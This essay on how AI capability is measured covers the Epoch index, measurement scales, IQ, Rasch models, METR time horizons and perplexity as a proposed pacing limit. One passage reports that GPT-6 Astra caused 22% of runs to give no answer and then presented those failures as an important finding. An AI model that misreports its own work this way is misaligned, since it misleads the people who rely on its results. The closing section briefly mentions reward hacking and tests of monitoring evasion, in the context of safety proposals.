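Nearly tied scores can hide different profiles among language models as well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Astra has a larger lead on the index's mathematics version, where it set a record of 170, but trails Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. The index scores can also change as new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*.

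Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a model's score was the share of those standards its work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%.

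The result is still a failure, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 crammed so much into a graphic that it was hard to read. But it had become reliable enough at drawing basic charts that Hong and colleagues dropped that task and partly automated it in their daily work.

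The next versions of the two models roughly tied on the index in November but no longer tied on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

A gap of this size is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose the index correlates at 0.8 with scores on the work test. Among models with the same index score, the variance in work test scores is then 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, of the total. The difference between two such models has twice that variance, so they will typically differ by √0.72, or 0.85, standard deviations. If the standard deviation on the work test is 20 points, that is 17 points. The index can be a good guide to whether a 2026 model will outperform one from 2023 but of little use for choosing between the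 top two.

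## The units of a single score, from IQ points to perplexity, 1946 to 2026

An index can rank a 2026 model above one from 2023 without giving any meaningful distance between them, because a distance requires units that are equal all along the scale. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this distinction in 1946, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. A committee of British scientists had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and Stevens thought the dispute was really about the meaning of "measurement". He sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information in them:

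| Scale | Example | Changes that do no harm | What one can say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that keep the order | A is harder than B |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | The rise from A to B equals the rise from B to C |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | A is twice as long as B |

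(He also had a fourth type for numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.) The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, since 68 is not twice 50.

Claims about the speed of progress, like Bostrom's growth equations, need at least an interval scale. Suppose three AI models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40. Progress seems to speed up, because the second gain is twice the first. But the logarithms of the scores are 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, which rise in equal steps. Taking logarithms keeps the order, so if the scores are only ordinal, they cannot show whether progress sped up.

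### How IQ gets its equal steps

The first IQs were ratios. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, so a ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old would get 1.2, or 120 after multiplying by 100. This breaks down for adults. A 40-year-old would need a mental age of 60 to have an IQ of 150, but the average 60-year-old does no better on the tests than the average 40-year-old. Test publishers now usually work from ranks:

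1. Give the test to a large reference sample and find what share of people of the same age score below a given mark.
2. Find the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it, in standard deviations from the middle.
3. Multiply by 15 and add 100.

A raw score at the 84th percentile becomes an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the mean of 100. A raw score at the 97.7th percentile becomes 130, two standard deviations above. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the publisher fitted the ranks to a bell curve. The share of the population within each step shrinks from 34% between 100 and 115 to 14% between 115 and 130 and 2% between 130 and 145.

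The bell curve is a reasonable guess, because a trait that adds up many small independent influences, like Thomson's totals of dice, follows one. But if the influences multiply, the trait has a long upper tail. On one such scale, people with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 would have 1, 1.35, 1.82 and 2.46 units of intelligence, so each step is larger than the last. Both scales put everyone in the same order, so we can't use the ranks to choose between them.

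This problem invalidates claims about the sizes of steps between scores, but not most research on intelligence. IQ correlates at 0.98 with percentile rank, so replacing one with the other would usually change a correlation with school marks very little.

### Whether an ability is a quantity at all

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argued that before measuring an attribute, psychologists have to find out whether it is a quantity, meaning that its levels are amounts that add up. Length is a quantity, since two rods can be laid end to end, but two people's reasoning abilities cannot be combined in this way. Michell thought that Stevens had helped psychologists avoid the question by defining measurement as assigning numerals according to a rule, which almost any test does. He considered it an open empirical question whether abilities are quantities, and argued that psychologists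 had assumed they were without testing it.

R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey had published a way to test it in 1964, which they called conjoint measurement. It examines how two influences trade off against each other. In a school test, these are the pupils' ability and the easiness of the questions. If both are quantities and their sum determines how well pupils do, the order of the results has to meet certain conditions. One is that a group that does better than another on one test must do better on all of them. These invented results meet that condition but fail a stricter one, double cancellation:

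| Share of answers right | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak pupils | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Average pupils | 25% | 40% | 65% |
| Strong pupils | 50% | 60% | 80% |

1. Weak pupils do better on the medium test (30%) than average pupils do on the hard one (25%). Going from hard to medium therefore more than makes up for the gap between weak and average pupils.
2. Average pupils do better on the easy test (65%) than strong pupils do on the medium one (60%). Going from medium to easy therefore more than makes up for the gap between average and strong pupils.
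3. If the amounts add up, going from hard to easy must more than make up for the gap between weak and strong pupils.
4. It does not, because weak pupils get 45% on the easy test and strong pupils get 50% on the hard one.

The table ranks the pupils and the tests without contradiction, but no numbers for ability and easiness can be added to reproduce it. Luce and Tukey proved that both attributes have interval scales when both conditions hold throughout, provided that a change in one attribute can always offset a change in the other and that no difference is infinitely larger than another. Sampling error makes the conditions difficult to check with real pupils. With a hundred pupils in each group, chance could easily produce the five-point gap in step 4.

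### Rasch's reply and its limits

Some psychometricians reply that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had already found a suitable model by 1960. It belongs to item response theory, as the Epoch index does. In Rasch's model, the odds of a right answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) depend only on the person's ability θ minus the question's difficulty *b*:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ − *b*

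If Anna's ability is 1.1 units above Ben's, her odds are three times his on every question. Where he has a 50% chance, she has 75%, and where he has a 10% chance, she has 25%. Ability and easiness add, so if the model is true, the chances of success meet Luce and Tukey's conditions. Chess ratings work the same way, in that a lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or masters.

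Real questions rarely fit Rasch's model well. The chance of success rises steeply with ability on some questions and slowly on others, so most item response models, including Epoch AI's, give each question or benchmark its own slope. One unit of ability then changes the odds of success by different factors on different questions, so the unit is no longer equal in Rasch's sense. A test designer can instead discard the questions that don't fit, but the good fit then results partly from that selection.

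Michell also noticed a paradox, which is that removing chance from a test would make it measure less. If chance played no part, everyone would solve every question up to their own level and none beyond it. The results would give a perfect order but would not show how far apart in difficulty two neighbouring questions were, because Rasch's units come from how often people slip on questions near their limit. One answer is that slips are informative about ability if success really is a matter of chance for a person of given ability, but much less so if they come from tiredness or careless marking.

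Even when Rasch's model fits the data perfectly, there is still a choice of scale. Suppose Ben, Anna and Carla have odds of 1, 3 and 9 of answering the same question correctly. On Rasch's scale, each is 1.1 units from the next. One could instead use the odds as scores and multiply ability by easiness rather than adding them, and the predictions would be the same. Carla's lead over Anna would then be three times Anna's lead over Ben.

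### A graph of AI progress without a vertical axis

The newsletter Understanding AI lists the scores of OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam: 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Scores had to level off near that limit, so the small gains after GPT-4 do not show that progress in intelligence almost stopped.

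*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post of August 2026, argues that every existing measure of AI capability has some problem with its units. The post divides measurement into two steps, from the score to what the test measures, and from what the test measures to what people care about. A runner who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but a footballer who runs twice as fast as another is not twice as good at football. Loose connections at both steps are enough for a higher score to be evidence of higher ability. The size of a difference between scores reflects the size of the difference in ability only if both connections are almost exact.

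Epoch AI calls its index linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But according to the post, these equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the model, as those of IQ come from the bell curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve puts scores of 50%, 73% and 88% one unit apart. With a straight line, the gap between 50% and 73% would be about one and a half times as large as the gap between 73% and 88%. The line and the curve fit the data almost equally well. Ho and colleagues found a fit of 0.868 for a straight line cut off at both ends and 0.864 for the curve, where 1 is perfect.

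The choice of curve has little effect on the order of the models or the broad trend, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. It does affect the size of the gaps between particular models. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 might be double GPT-4's gain over GPT-3, although many people had found the earlier gain more impressive. Sparse data for the early models may explain the disagreement, but even with perfect data, the relative size of the two gains would depend on the assumed curve.

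The same uncertainty affects the apparent acceleration of AI around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links it to models that reason at length before answering, but found no acceleration on an index made from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2 alone. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not recently trained their models for those conditions. The forum post suggests that the tests changed. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older benchmarks, and most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which the new models are best. If the benchmarks' real curves differ in shape, a change in the tests can appear on the index as a change in the models. The post describes this evidence as far from conclusive. Similarly, when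 researchers join school tests for different ages into one scale, children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down depending on the method.

### Hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models in time, a unit defined independently of the tests. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes. Time has equal units and a true zero, so "twice as long" has a definite meaning. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to about three and a half for models released in 2024 and 2025, a rate at which the horizon grows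 roughly tenfold per year.

Equal increases in time horizon are not equal increases in capability. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The upgrade amounts to 1.3 doublings of the time horizon.

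The post suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the time horizon. Consistent with this, each additional 6% of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon, as did five points on Epoch AI's index when it launched. The nearly straight line of the index and the steep curve of the time horizon may therefore show the same progress on different axes.

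The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers did tasks from METR's code about ten times faster than the people it hired to be timed.

Working time also leaves out the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged by type of task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete. Automatic marking favours tidy tasks with a clear right answer. METR's *Notes* include a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half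 of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Dollars are equal units too, but a model's horizon would change with wages or computing prices even if the model stayed the same.

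### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, its losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30. The average is 0.83 and the perplexity is 2.3, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

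A language model's average loss measures how compactly the model can store text, because a good predictor is also a good compressor. Dividing the loss in nats per token by 0.693 gives the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to about one bit per token.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. He reported OpenAI's losses from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On a sample of the company's own code, GPT-3.5 had an average loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other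 measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Pachocki's best argument is that new abilities have accompanied falling loss for years, while one benchmark after another has become too easy. But he acknowledges that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss can show that a new model predicts better than the last one, but not what else it will be able to do.

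Zero is also of limited use as a reference point on this scale, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki notes that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Going from 0.70 to 0.60 removes half of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.5, but only a fifth if it is 0.2.

Comparisons between companies are even harder because developers use different texts and divide them into tokens differently. If one model divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, its loss per token will be 11% higher even if it predicts the text equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions a concern that OpenAI's own record may not correct for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

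In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Using perplexity instead of loss, which is its logarithm, would still give an acceleration of more than six times.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pachocki similarly attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

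The loss record and the Epoch AI index differ on when progress sped up. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, but the index shows progress accelerating during that period, around 2024.

### What prediction leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and assist users. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

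| OpenAI model | Average loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their index scores differ by up to 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by this index.

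Kaplan's argument needs only the order of the models, so it holds even though the index's units are a convention and those of loss are real. Rescaling the index leaves o3 above GPT-4.5, although a different choice of benchmarks could change that. Loss has a much better unit than the index but is a worse guide to which of these models can do more. A well-defined unit makes a number a precise measure of something, in this case text prediction, but doesn't establish that the thing measured is intelligence. Similarly, a person who responds in half the time is exactly twice as fast but not twice as intelligent.

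A limit on loss would also be easy to evade. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in a thousand contains that letter, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability so low that its loss on them is 100, its average loss rises by 0.1, for example from 0.70 to 0.80. The model would still be almost as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

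Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine several measures, including benchmark indices, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also proposes placing independent auditors in the companies and making developers wait before they use a new model to build its successor.
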